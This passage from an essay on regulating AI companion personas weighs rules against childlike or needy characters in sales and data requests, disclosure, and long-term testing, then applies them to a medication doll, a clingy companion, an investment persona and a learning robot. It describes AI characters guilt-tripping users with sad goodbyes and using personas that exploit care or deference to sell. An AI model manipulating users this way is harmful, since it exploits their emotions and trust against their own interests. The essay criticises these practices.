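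**No childlike persona in selling or data requests.** The evidence for this restriction is thinner, since the links between cuteness and buying are mostly correlations. But developers would give up little, because few products need a childlike character to ask for a credit card number. Companies could avoid having to define "childlike" by showing every purchase and privacy choice on a plain screen with no character. However, the character might already have persuaded the user before that screen appeared.

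**Making personas adult by default** is the least convincing of the proposals. Nobody has shown that a childlike companion harms users more than an equally needy adult, and Replika's users felt guilty about characters they saw as friends and partners. If adult characters also seem more capable, the rule might increase misplaced trust in their advice. A better rule would be that characters of any age are not needy by default.

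**Disclosure.** People are entitled to know that they are talking to a machine, and telling them places almost no burden on developers. Turkle's experiment with Cog suggests that knowing this won't stop them from wanting to look after the machine. Telling users something more specific, such as that the company wrote the character's sad goodbye, might work better, but this needs testing.

Before release, a company could randomly give some users a version without the caregiving cue and compare the results. The CNRS Ethics Committee (2024), which advises France's national research organisation, called for large, long-term studies of how social robots affect attachment and people's freedom to make their own decisions. Guilt may take months to develop, so a two-week trial before release could miss it, and companies would have to keep measuring afterwards. A company could also use the tests to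 find out which plea works best. Independent researchers should therefore see the results, which should include whether users regretted the time they spent.

### Applying the rules to four cases

A doll like Hyodol can ask its owner to hold its hand after she takes a pill. The request supports her health, and she loses nothing by refusing. A doll that says it will be upset if she forgets is harder to defend. Babel and colleagues might allow this during chemotherapy, with her consent. For lifelong blood pressure tablets, it would mean years of guilt over something that an ordinary reminder might achieve. It could also harm her if her doctor stopped the prescription and nobody updated the doll. The developer should keep the reminder and the hand-holding but remove the distress, and a person should ask the owner's permission before the doll reports anything to a welfare centre.

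The rule against pleas applies directly to a companion that says it will be lonely. An adult who has deliberately chosen a clingy character could still have it act that way during the story, but when the user says goodnight, the character should say goodnight too. Children shouldn't be allowed to turn neediness on, since they are less able to judge in advance how it will affect them.

A silver-haired, calm-voiced persona that sells investments draws on users' deference rather than their care. A ban on childlike personas in selling would therefore miss it, and a rule favouring adult personas would approve of it. There is little evidence that looking old would help it sell, beyond one survey about doctors. The greater danger is a false claim, such as forty years of experience in the markets, and ordinary rules against misleading customers are better suited to that. But if the persona hints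 that it is struggling and that a sale would help, it is appealing to care, so the rule on selling should cover needy personas of any age.

A learning robot that asks a child for help is the easiest case to defend, provided it really learns from the child. Its request is then honest, and the child benefits from answering it. It still shouldn't say it will be sad when the child wants to stop. Children don't seem to need that encouragement. When Turkle's team introduced 60 children to Cog and another robot, Kismet, the children quickly took on the role of teacher, and one promised to protect Kismet "against all evil".

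Babel and colleagues worry about when to tell a child that such a robot isn't a person, which they call the "Santa Claus AI" problem. The children who saw how Cog worked went straight back to playing with it, so a teacher could probably explain the robot on the first day without spoiling the lesson.
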